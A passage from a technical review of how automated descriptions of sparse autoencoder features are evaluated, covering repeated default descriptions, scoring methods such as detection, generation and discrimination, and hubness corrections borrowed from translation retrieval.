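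Repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but it doesn't work for counting shared descriptions. He et al. use it to calculate confidence intervals for their accuracy scores, and it works well for an average score. But drawing 1,000 features with replacement from a set of 1,000 produces about 500 pairs that are two copies of the same feature, and each would count as a shared description. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids the problem.

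### Controls with zero, random and shuffled vectors

A tester can find an explainer's default description by removing the injected vector. With the adapters of Pepper and colleagues, this can be done by injecting a vector of zeros. The method of He and colleagues rescales each vector to the length of the activation it joins, which is impossible for a vector of zeros, so a tester would have to skip the injection. To detect collapse, the tester can then count how many real features receive the default or a close paraphrase of it. Pepper and colleagues publish several defaults but not this count.

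Random vectors, which should have the same length as the real feature vectors, show how the explainer describes a direction with no assigned meaning. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given feature is typically about 0.016, so a random vector resembles no feature in particular. If the explainer gives most random vectors the same phrase, that phrase is its default output for directions it can't interpret. Real features that receive the same phrase should then be checked further.

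*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes random and shuffled controls in a different kind of experiment, in which researchers translated activations from one model and injected them into another. When they injected random vectors of the right length instead, accuracy fell to zero, which ruled out the possibility that any vector of that length would work.

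Shuffling the vectors among the features can change an explainer's accuracy score but not the number of repeated descriptions, since the explainer produces the same descriptions in a different order. If descriptions score almost as well on the wrong features as on the right ones, they contain little information about any particular feature.

A shuffle has to change the pairing for every feature. The Pythia researchers swapped vectors only between prompts of equal length, so 13 of their 396 samples had no partner and kept their own vector. They repeated the test on the other 383 and found the same harmful effect. Collapse causes a similar problem because a random shuffle can give a feature an identical description. In the worked case, this would happen to about 16 percent of the features, and their scores couldn't fall. It is best to report the result for the remaining features separately.

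An explainer that gives identical outputs may still have read the vectors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But the oracle had picked up useful information that its answers didn't reveal. The gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

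A similar test for feature descriptions would compare the probability of the reference description given the right vector with its probability given another feature's vector. If the right vector makes that description much more likely but the explainer still writes its default, the problem is in how the output is chosen, and different decoding might fix it. Better decoding won't help if the vector makes no difference to the probability.

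### The collision analysis of He and colleagues

He et al. come closest to running this kind of test on a trained explainer. For 2,000 held-out features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, they compared Neuronpedia's default descriptions, descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and descriptions by their own explainer after preference training. That training rewards descriptions that lead to texts that activate the feature.

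The 2,000 features form 1,999,000 pairs. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions and between embeddings of the two descriptions. They called the 10 percent of pairs with the least similar decoder directions (199,900 pairs) "vector-distant". Their main measure is the share of vector-distant pairs whose description similarity is in the top 10 percent of all pairs.

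| Descriptions | Distant pairs with highly similar descriptions | Average similarity of descriptions in distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| Trained explainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

If the descriptions had nothing to do with the vectors, the expected share would be 10 percent. Let $T$ be the event that a pair's descriptions are among the most similar tenth, and $D$ the event that its vectors are distant. When the two are independent,

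$$P(T \mid D) = P(T) = 0.10,$$

or 19,990 of the distant pairs. The trained explainer had about 7,500, Claude about 13,300 and Neuronpedia about 31,800.

Neuronpedia's result is strange because it is above 10 percent, which means that features with very different directions were more likely than average to have similar descriptions. He and colleagues don't explain this. One possible explanation is that some features point away from most others and also tend to get vague descriptions such as "technical terms related to". A few hundred such features could have a large effect, because each feature belongs to 1,999 pairs.

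The explainer's low figure is encouraging because the finished explainer shows far less of this fault than the Neuronpedia descriptions used in its supervised training. But He and colleagues report this figure only for the final explainer, not for the version trained on descriptions alone, to which the arguments about repeated training data and default answers apply most directly. Preference training may have removed an earlier collapse, or the explainer may never have collapsed.

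The test also favors the explainer because it uses decoder directions to decide which features are different, and the decoder direction is the explainer's only information about a feature. Any explainer whose output changes gradually with its input will tend to describe similar vectors similarly, whether or not the descriptions are correct. Claude and the model behind Neuronpedia's descriptions worked from activating texts, so they did not have this advantage. Measuring the distance between features by the overlap in their activating texts would be fairer.

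"Distant" is also a weak condition. In 4,096 dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. If decoder directions were random, the most distant tenth of pairs would be those with a cosine similarity below about −0.02, or an angle above about 91 degrees. Real decoder directions have more structure than that, and He and colleagues don't give their cutoff, but many of the distant pairs may be hardly more different in direction than an ordinary pair.

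A large shared group could also fit within the explainer's 3.74 percent. Suppose that an explainer gives one description to a fraction $p$ of features, regardless of their directions. Then $p^2$ of the distant pairs have identical descriptions, and

$$p^2 \le 0.0374 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.19.$$

Up to 19 percent of the features, or nearly 390 of the 2,000, could have had the same description. If those features had similar directions, the group could be even larger, because few of its pairs would count as distant. A count of identical descriptions would show the group's actual size, but He and colleagues don't report one.

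Percentile ranks also can't detect a uniform drift toward vagueness, because the cutoff for "highly similar" is calculated separately for each set of descriptions. If every description became vaguer and all the similarities rose together, the cutoff would rise too and the share would stay the same. The average similarities in the table would partly show such a drift, and they rank the three sets in the same order. But they also depend on length and stock openings, and there is no baseline for specific descriptions of unrelated things, so the gap between 0.406 and 0.383 is hard to interpret.

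### Identical outputs across different inputs

Zhao and colleagues counted identical output strings, but for text activations rather than SAE features. Their model generates a reconstruction of a short text from the activation at its last token. They tested it on 1,560 texts from six sources, including news, Wikipedia and users' chatbot requests. In their main comparison, at most 0.4 percent of the outputs, or about six, were identical to the output for another text. In a separate comparison of training rewards, the highest rate was 0.8 percent.

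The same models often repeated themselves within an output. After four rounds of preference training, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats in 55.5 percent of one model's outputs, but only 0.1 percent of its outputs matched another output. A model can evidently repeat itself within an output without giving different inputs the same answer.

A feature explainer is likely to produce more duplicates than Zhao and colleagues' model did. They removed exact duplicates and near copies from their data, so their model trained on almost no repeated targets. Its outputs also averaged between 26 and 52 words, and two outputs of that length rarely match word for word, even if both are vague. They would not have counted "an award ceremony was held" and "an awards ceremony took place" as duplicates. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on distinct targets rarely gives the same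 fixed output for different inputs, at least when its input is as rich as a text activation.

### Retrieving topics from their descriptions

A more demanding test checks whether a description identifies its subject among many alternatives. Pepper and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia topics. They recorded the model's activation after a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas", subtracted the average over all topics, and had an adapter describe the result. The embedding model GTE-large then compared the description with about 50,000 documents, each containing the title and descriptions of one topic.

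| Adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | Right topic first | Right topic in first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics, full matrix | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| Trained on topics, scaling and bias | 79.4% | 97.9% |
| Trained on Llama Scope features, scaling and bias | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Trained on Llama Scope features, with low-rank matrix | 0.8% | 13.4% |
| Trained on Goodfire features, scaling and bias | 8.4% | 42.9% |
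| Trained on Goodfire features, with low-rank matrix | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| Untrained | 1.3% | 17.2% |

These figures use the best of six descriptions for each topic, the one for which the right topic ranked highest. With a single description, the full-matrix adapter put the right topic first 82.9 percent of the time.

The adapter's descriptions were right for 82.9 percent of the topics, which rules out widespread exact repetition on them. Each description has only one nearest document and so can be right for only one topic, which means the adapter must have written a different description for each topic it got right. This is the clearest evidence that a trained explainer can stay specific on unseen vectors, but the adapter had unique descriptions to learn from, and its vectors differ from SAE features in their geometry.

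The adapters trained on SAE features did badly, and one of the four, trained on Llama Scope features with a low-rank matrix, did worse than no training on both measures. Complete collapse can't be the reason, because if an adapter wrote the same six descriptions for every topic, the top 100 results for each would cover at most 600 documents, or about 1.2 percent of the collection. Even the weakest adapter reached 13.4 percent.

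For the two adapters with only scaling and a bias, the right topic ranked in the top 100 about five times as often as it ranked first. Broad descriptions would produce this pattern. For example, Tchaikovsky might rank in the top 100 for "a nineteenth-century composer" but would seldom rank first. But specific descriptions of related topics would produce it too, and Pepper and colleagues don't show the descriptions. These adapters were also given a kind of vector they hadn't been trained on. Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar. The right topic ranked first 81.3 percent of the time for the best adapter trained on topics and 0.3 to 3.2 percent of the time for those trained on SAE features.

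The search can have hubs, which are topics that rank first for many descriptions, including accurate descriptions of other topics. This may happen when a topic's document lies near the center of the embedding space. The explainer would then appear to confuse topics that it had described correctly. To find the cause, the tester can count the distinct descriptions as well as the topics they retrieve. A topic that ranks first for 200 different descriptions may be a hub, but if it ranks first because 200 vectors got the same description, the problem is in the explainer.

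Another baseline from Pepper and colleagues could help identify hubs. They told Qwen models the name of each topic, asked for a description that didn't use it, and ran the same search. If the search wrongly returns a topic for many of these descriptions, that topic would be a hub whichever explainer was being tested. Hubs can't be a severe problem for specific descriptions, since the best adapter reached 93.7 percent, but they may affect vague descriptions more. The same concern applies to the embeddings in the collision analysis, where a description near the center could look similar to many others.

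### How much collapse researchers have observed

No one has yet shown or ruled out that a trained explainer gives the same few descriptions to a large share of unseen SAE features. Meng et al., He et al. and Pepper et al. all tested explainers on unseen features, but none reports the number of distinct descriptions. The best available figure, the 3.74 percent of distant pairs, makes it very unlikely that one explainer, after preference training, used a single phrase for most features. Smaller groups of features could still share a description, especially if they are related.

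Vagueness in individual answers is better documented. *Building Better Activation Oracles* scores whether an oracle's account of a model's reasoning is concrete and specific to the problem. On a scale adjusted for chance, where higher is better, the original oracle scored 0.076 and an improved version scored 0.205. Both had plenty of room to improve, although the researchers warn that judge models are unreliable on open-ended answers. These scores don't show whether the vague answers resembled one another.

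The supervised version of the explainer by He and colleagues would be a good one to test next. It was trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which did worst in the collision analysis, and it had not yet undergone the preference training that could have hidden the effect. He and colleagues have released their code, and a few thousand short descriptions would be enough for the count.

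## Why accuracy scores miss repeated descriptions

Developers usually score an explainer by how well its descriptions predict when features activate. These scores test one feature at a time, so an explainer can score well even if it gives the same description to hundreds of features.

### Detection scoring step by step

Paulo and colleagues calculate a detection score as follows:

1. They collect 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 random texts that don't activate it.
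2. They show a judge model the description and five shuffled texts at a time.
3. The judge answers 1 for each text that fits the description and 0 for each that doesn't.
4. The score is the share of correct answers.

Their pipeline's descriptions had a median score of 0.74, while random descriptions scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Suppose that a feature responds only to code in the Dart language and that its description is "programming code". Suppose also that 4 percent of random texts contain code and that the judge makes no mistakes. The judge accepts all 100 activating texts and wrongly accepts about four of the others, so the score is 0.98. More generally, if a description covers all of a feature's texts and a share $q$ of the random ones, the score is

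$$\frac{1}{2}\big[1 + (1 - q)\big] = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

The accuracy score of a description like "programming code" depends on how common code is, but not on which kind of code activates the feature. A hundred features that each respond to a different programming language could all have this description and score about 0.98. A perfect description would score only about 0.02 higher.

A specific description that omits a tenth of the feature's range loses more than that. It misses 10 of the 100 activating texts and scores 0.95, even if it fits none of the non-activating texts. The score can therefore favor a description that is much too broad over one that is slightly too narrow.

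Broad descriptions are sometimes correct. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a description about buffers that separate or protect things scored 0.74, while a broader one that also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy" scored 0.93. Extremely vague descriptions do score lower. For a feature about food, a description of words near prepositions and articles scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for one that mentioned food. Detection can therefore expose a default description unrelated to the feature, but it often misses one that names the right general subject.

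"Plural nouns" would do badly on this test because most passages of 32 tokens contain a plural noun. If 80 percent of the random texts contained one, the score would be 0.60. It would do much better in fuzzing, the test of marked tokens that Chen examined. Few tokens marked at random are plural nouns, so the description could score well for a hundred features that respond to different kinds of plurals. One real description, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the context.

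Small tests make broad descriptions even harder to catch. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the test in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, as using four activating texts and ten random ones. If 4 percent of random texts contain code, the chance that none of the ten does is $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$. The description "programming code" would then get a perfect score for about two thirds of the hundred programming features.

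### What the proposition proves

McCann states the problem formally. Suppose that features $f$ and $g$ have the same description, $E(f) = E(g)$, and activate on exactly the same texts in a test set $T$. Then any detection-style score $S$ satisfies

$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T).$$

$f$ and $g$ get the same score because the score depends only on the description and on which texts activate the feature, and these are the same for both.

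This is nearly true by definition, and McCann calls it "trivial in form". It also covers the case in which repetition is easiest to defend, where two features activate on exactly the same texts and no description of when they activate could distinguish them.

Features with the same description can have different activation patterns, though McCann expects the patterns, and therefore the scores, to be similar. A Dart feature and a Swift feature may never activate on the same text, yet "programming code" scores 0.98 for both, because the random texts in each feature's test seldom include the other language.

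McCann also predicts that explainers selected for high detection scores will produce increasingly generic descriptions. The formula only partly supports this prediction. A generic description can't outscore a perfect one, but it can outscore a specific one with small omissions, which real descriptions usually have.

Comparing the score with a shuffled description's score doesn't solve the problem. In one of Chen's tests, predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the judge model used the descriptions. But a shuffled description usually comes from an unrelated feature, and on the Dart feature, "programming code" would score much higher than a description of plural nouns. Swapping descriptions between similar features would be a stricter test.

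### Harder negatives

Random texts make weak negative examples because most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data. Paulo and colleagues point out that a random text is unlikely to contain even the token a feature responds to, so the test can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

Ma and colleagues instead use close negatives, which are non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones. For the Dart feature, these might be passages of Swift or Java. A judge would say that nearly all of them match the description "programming code", so the score would fall from 0.98 toward 0.5.

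EleutherAI, a research group, reported a similar experiment in July 2024, using prompted descriptions of GPT-2 features. For each feature, the group drew the non-activating texts from those that most strongly activated the ten features with the most similar decoder directions. Balanced accuracy, which weights activating and non-activating texts equally, fell from over 80 percent to about chance. It rose again when the non-activating texts came from less similar features.

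Many of the descriptions were probably too broad to separate similar features. Some of these negatives may also have activated the original feature, because similar features often respond to the same texts and EleutherAI didn't filter for this. The judge would then have been marked wrong for some correct answers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. If the judge classified true negatives from similar features as accurately as random ones, its accuracy would fall to chance only if every supposed negative activated the feature.

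### Writing texts from the description

Generation scoring reverses the test. A model writes texts from a description, and the score is the hit rate, the share of those texts that activate the feature. If one in a hundred texts written from "programming code" uses Dart, the description scores 0.01 for the Dart feature, although its detection score is 0.98. When EleutherAI had a model write ten texts from each of 300 descriptions, many descriptions failed to produce texts that activated their features.

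High generation scores also limit how different two features with the same description can be. If a tester uses the same texts for both features and each activates on at least 90 percent of them, then both activate together on at least 80 percent. The features may still differ on less typical texts, which a model is unlikely to write.

Generation scoring can miss descriptions that are too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Texts generated from a description that mentions only "don't" would still activate the feature, so the description would score high.

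A low score can also result from the feature rather than its description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a model 15 texts that activated a feature, without a description, and had it write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's detection test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Human raters checked a sample of the new texts that failed to activate their feature and found 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for real activating texts. These features evidently do not activate on some texts that seem to belong to their concept.

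If texts modeled on a feature's examples activate it but texts written from its description don't, the problem is probably the description. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding automated descriptions to the examples made the resulting texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

### Separate measures in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, split description quality into four measures:

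| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the description activate the feature more strongly than random texts |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that express the described concept activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't |
| Purity | Whether the natural texts that activate the feature most strongly all express the concept |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often |

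One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because texts about ordinary belts didn't activate the feature. Low clarity with high responsiveness and purity therefore suggests that a description is on the right subject but too broad.

Puri and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, using descriptions from Neuronpedia and from their own prompted pipeline:

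| Descriptions | SAE size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16K | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65K | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| FADE pipeline | 16K | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FADE pipeline | 65K | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

In the larger SAE, clarity was about a third lower for Neuronpedia and about a fifth lower for the other pipeline, while responsiveness and purity were less than a tenth lower. This would happen if features became narrower but their descriptions stayed broad. However, Tian and colleagues found that features in larger SAEs are also less sensitive on average, which would lower clarity even if the descriptions were good.

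None of the four measures compares one feature with another. They can show that "plural nouns" is too broad for a feature but not how many other features have the same description.

### Discrimination scoring

McCann proposes a score that does compare features. For a feature $f$ with description $E(f)$, it works like this:

1. Record which texts in a shared corpus activate each feature.
2. Find the $k$ features whose activating texts overlap most with those of $f$, using Jaccard similarity.
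3. For each of these neighbors $g$, sample $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give a judge the description of $f$ and have it estimate how likely each text is to activate the feature.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher estimate.

If $\mathcal{D}(f)$ is the set of neighbors and $J$ is the judge's estimate, the discrimination score is

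$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} P\big[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big].$$

If "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, the judge has to guess, and the score should be about 0.5. But the formula as written counts ties as failures, so a judge that gave every text an estimate of 0.99 would produce a score of zero. Counting each tie as half a success would fix this.

With $k = 8$ and $m = 4$, there are 32 pairs, so the judge has to assess 64 texts per feature. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, but that seems too high because the test by Paulo and colleagues already uses 200 texts. Based on their token counts, assessing 64 texts one at a time would take about 41,000 input tokens, compared with about 34,000 for 200 texts in groups of five. For a trained explainer, the bigger drawback may be having to record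 activations over a corpus, which such explainers are meant to avoid.

A score based on 32 pairs is also imprecise. If the judge guessed independently on every pair, the score would fall between about 0.33 and 0.67 roughly 95 percent of the time. An average over many features would be more reliable.

McCann hasn't run the test with a judge model, so there are no discrimination scores for any explainer. The closest evidence is the EleutherAI experiment, which suggests that many prompted descriptions would score poorly.

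The choice of neighbors could make the test miss some collapses. A Dart feature and a Swift feature rarely activate on the same text, so their Jaccard similarity is close to zero, and the test might never compare them even if both are described as "programming code". To detect collapse, a tester should also compare features with the same or similar descriptions. McCann acknowledges that choosing neighbors differently would change the scores and conjectures that the rankings would be fairly stable, but this is untested.

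### Dividing by the number of features

McCann also suggests a cheaper correction, which divides a description's detection score by the number of features that have it:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{S_{\text{det}}}{n}.$$

Adjusting the score needs no further judge calls. If "plural nouns" had a detection score of 0.95 for one of the 101 features in McCann's corpus that share that description, the adjusted score would be 0.009.

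The correction also lowers the scores of true descriptions. If two features respond to the word "she", the score for the description "she" drops from 0.95 to 0.475. A useless description that no other feature has would keep its chance score of 0.50 and rank higher. Adjusted scores also fall as the test set grows, because a larger set contains more features with the same description.

Rewording a description easily avoids the penalty, because "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different descriptions. An explainer trained to maximize the adjusted score could learn to vary its wording without adding information, so the number of features that share a description is better used to choose which features to inspect than as a training target.

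### When sharing is correct

Some features are near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs for redundancy, meaning distinct features with nearly identical decoder directions. The features that contributed most to the total activation tended to be more redundant and less interpretable than others. A trained explainer given two nearly identical vectors should describe them the same way, because it has no basis for telling them apart.

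SAEs can also split one concept across several features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers find where automated descriptions go wrong. An expert using it found one feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but seemingly not to "state", and another that responded only to "state". Each description looked right by itself, and the expert noticed the problem only when comparing the two features. The division between these features is arbitrary, so giving both the same description would hide a fault in the SAE. Describing the first as "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" would be awkward but accurate.

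Such splits were rare in the study, in which three experts each sorted all 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-9B SAE. Each expert labeled about 85 to 105 features by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. The tool checked for splits only among features with fairly similar decoder directions.

| Category | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Well explained | 45–51% |
| No coherent activation pattern | 43–46% |
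| Description missed a pattern in wording or context | 5–9% |
| Arbitrary split of one concept | 0.1–0.3% |

If these figures are roughly right, most failures come from the SAE and not from the model that wrote the descriptions, so better prompts wouldn't fix them.

However, the classifier's labels were unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labeled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, an F1 score that gives every category equal weight. The experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The finding that incoherent features are common is more reliable than any single feature's label.

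Accuracy scores often failed to identify the incoherent features. A rule based only on scores, including detection and fuzzing, classed 58 percent of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained. Its lenient cutoff may be part of the reason. The rule required an average score of only 0.35, although chance level on each test is 0.5.

### What a description should add

Features in different layers can share a description because they represent the same concept. Adding "in layer 12" would make the wording unique, but the layer number is already known and doesn't explain what the feature means. It is better to store the layer separately and count repeated descriptions within each layer.

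Context is worth adding to a description when it affects whether the feature activates. "Plural nouns in algebra" is a better description than "plural nouns" if the feature doesn't activate on plurals elsewhere. If it activates on plurals in any text, the longer description is wrong, even though it is more distinctive.

Two features can also respond to similar texts but affect the model's output differently. EleutherAI describes a feature that activated on a wide range of function words and punctuation marks, a pattern that many features could share. It promoted much more specific tokens, including "she", "her" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma 2 9B. The feature made the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

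A trained explainer may be able to describe such effects well. It receives the feature's decoder direction, and multiplying that direction by the model's output matrix gives an estimate of which tokens the feature promotes. The direction is less informative about which texts activate the feature, because the encoder determines that.

He and colleagues test descriptions of these effects by amplifying a feature while the model writes, then comparing the text with texts written while they amplify two random features. Random features make this comparison too easy, just as random texts do in detection scoring. A description such as "promotes pronouns" could pass this test for many different pronoun features, so a stricter test would replace the random features with ones that have similar effects.

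## Correcting retrieval with normalization and reversed ranking

A retriever that matches each feature to a description separately can give all of them the same description. Developers can correct this without retraining by also measuring how similar each description is to other features. Researchers designed these corrections for translation and image search, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from those fields.

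### A worked example

Suppose that a description bank has three entries and that three features have these invented cosine similarities to them:

| | "technical terms" | "Dart code" | "superscript tags" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Feature 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Feature 3 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Column mean | 0.613 | 0.420 | 0.387 |

Plain retrieval takes the largest number in each row, so all three features get "technical terms". But that description has a similarity of about 0.6 to everything, whereas 0.59 is unusually high for "Dart code". Subtracting the column means takes this into account:

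| | "technical terms" | "Dart code" | "superscript tags" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.013 | **0.170** | −0.087 |
| Feature 2 | −0.003 | −0.070 | **0.193** |
| Feature 3 | **0.017** | −0.100 | −0.107 |

Each feature now gets a different description. Reversed ranking sorts the features within each column and gives each feature the description for which it ranks highest. The result is the same, because feature 1 ranks first for "Dart code", feature 2 for "superscript tags" and feature 3 for "technical terms".

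Most of the corrections below can be written in one form. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between feature $i$ and description $j$, they choose

$$\arg\max_j\,(S_{ij} - c_j),$$

where $c_j$ is a penalty that is larger for descriptions that are similar to many features. To calculate it, they need a reference set, which is a collection of feature vectors. Nobody has to know the right descriptions for these features.

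### Centering

Centering subtracts the average vector from every vector. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the vector of feature $i$, $\mathbf{y}_j$ the vector of description $j$, both of length one, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average of $N$ reference features. Then

$$\langle \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}},\, \mathbf{y}_j \rangle = S_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S_{nj}.$$

Centering the features is therefore the same as subtracting the column means. It also needs the least computation of the corrections, with one average vector and one inner product per description. Centering the descriptions instead subtracts the same amount from every number in a feature's row, so it doesn't change which description is chosen unless the system then rescales the vectors to length one.

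The correction matters most when the vectors share a large component, as CLIP's do. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate cones. Even unrelated images usually have a positive cosine similarity, and so do unrelated captions.

### Scaling and reversed retrieval

*Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem* (Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni, 2014) tested two other corrections on English-to-Italian translation. A learned linear map converted an English word's vector into a predicted Italian vector, and the system then searched 200,000 Italian words for the one with the closest vector.

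One correction divides each column by its length:

$$S'_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{n} S_{nj}^2}}.$$

In the worked example, the column lengths are 1.06, 0.76 and 0.71, and the three features again get three different descriptions. However, this method inflates the scores of descriptions that fit none of the features. If an irrelevant fourth description had similarities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, its scaled value for feature 1 would be 0.82, which is higher than the 0.78 for "Dart code". Subtracting the column mean instead would give it only 0.007.

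The other correction is reversed retrieval, which chooses

$$\arg\min_j\,\big[\text{Rank}_j(i) - S_{ij}\big].$$

$\text{Rank}_j(i)$ is the position of feature $i$ when the reference features are sorted by their similarity to description $j$. Subtracting $S_{ij}$ breaks ties in favor of the more similar description. Ties are common when the bank is large. With 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 reference features, each feature ranks first for ten descriptions on average. If the reference set contains only feature $i$, that feature ranks first for every description, so the method is the same as plain retrieval.

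Reversed retrieval takes more computation than centering because it uses the similarity between every description and every reference feature. It differs from the reversed regression of Shigeto and colleagues because it changes only the search and not the map.

Dinu and colleagues used the 1,500 test words and 20,000 other English words as the reference set. They also tested the method on matching images with words, where chance accuracy was 0.02 percent.

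| Task | Plain | Scaled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian, 5,000 training pairs | 30.3% | 33.1% | 37.7% |
| English to Italian, 20,000 training pairs | 25.1% | 32.9% | 37.9% |
| Finding the word for an image | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Finding an image for a word | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Many of the hubs were junk, such as the string "11/09/2002", which came up as the translation of "backwardness" and was among the 20 nearest neighbors of 110 English words. Reversed retrieval found the right translation, "arretratezza", and reduced the number of such words from 110 to 24. In the search for image labels, it reduced the largest such count from 190 to 20, but accuracy reached only 1.5 percent, since removing hubs doesn't help much when the vectors are hard to match.

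### Inverted softmax

A softmax turns similarities into probabilities that add up to one. Normally they add up over the descriptions competing for a feature. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, make them add up over the features instead:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta S_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{\beta S_{nj}}}.$$

The full formula has another factor, but it is the same for all of a feature's descriptions, so it doesn't change their order. With $\beta = 10$, feature 1 in the worked example scores 0.29 for "technical terms" and 0.86 for "Dart code".

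Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives the penalty

$$c_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_n e^{\beta S_{nj}}.$$

For small $\beta$, this is the column mean plus a constant that is the same for every description. For large $\beta$, it approaches the highest value in the column. Smith and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to known translations. To save computation, they summed over only 1,500 randomly chosen source words.

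The method raised accuracy from 36.9 to 41.7 percent for English to Italian and from 32.2 to 37.3 percent for Italian to English. In searches for whole sentences, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 67.8 percent for English to Italian but fell from 65.6 to 48.6 percent for Italian to English. During fitting, $\beta$ had grown without limit, so each penalty depended almost entirely on the most similar reference sentence. That makes the method fragile, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell in only one direction.

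### Cross-domain similarity local scaling

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) avoids fitting $\beta$. It comes from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. In the notation used here, the score is

$$\text{CSLS}_{ij} = 2S_{ij} - r_i - r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the average similarity between feature $i$ and its $K$ nearest descriptions, and $r_j$ is the average similarity between description $j$ and its $K$ nearest reference features. Since $r_i$ is the same for every description of a feature, it doesn't affect which one ranks first. The choice depends only on $S_{ij} - r_j/2$, so the penalty is half the average of the $K$ highest values in the column. With $K = 2$, the penalties in the worked example are 0.310, 0.235 and 0.220, and each feature again gets its own description.

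Conneau and colleagues compared this with plain retrieval and inverted softmax on 1,500 English words per language, searching 200,000 words for each one. The table shows how often a correct translation ranked first.

| From English to | Plain | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| French | 74.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| German | 68.4% | 71.1% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.7% |
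| Chinese | 40.6% | 35.7% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 22.1% | 29.0% | 29.3% |

CSLS did at least as well as the other two methods when translating from English into each of the six languages, but inverted softmax was slightly better when translating Russian, Chinese and Esperanto into English. The results were essentially the same for $K = 5$, 10 and 50. CSLS also raised accuracy on Italian-to-English sentence search from 53.5 to 69.5 percent.

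CSLS doesn't help everywhere. *ADELT* (2023), which describes a system for translating code between deep-learning libraries, tested CSLS for matching the libraries' keywords but did not adopt it.

### Balancing how often each description is used

Sinkhorn normalization goes further and requires every description to receive an equal share of the features. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, look for a table of non-negative weights $\pi_{ij}$ that maximizes

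$$\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} + \tau H(\pi).$$

With $m$ features and $n$ descriptions, each row must sum to $1/m$ and each column to $1/n$. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the weights are more spread out, and $\tau$ controls how much the entropy counts.

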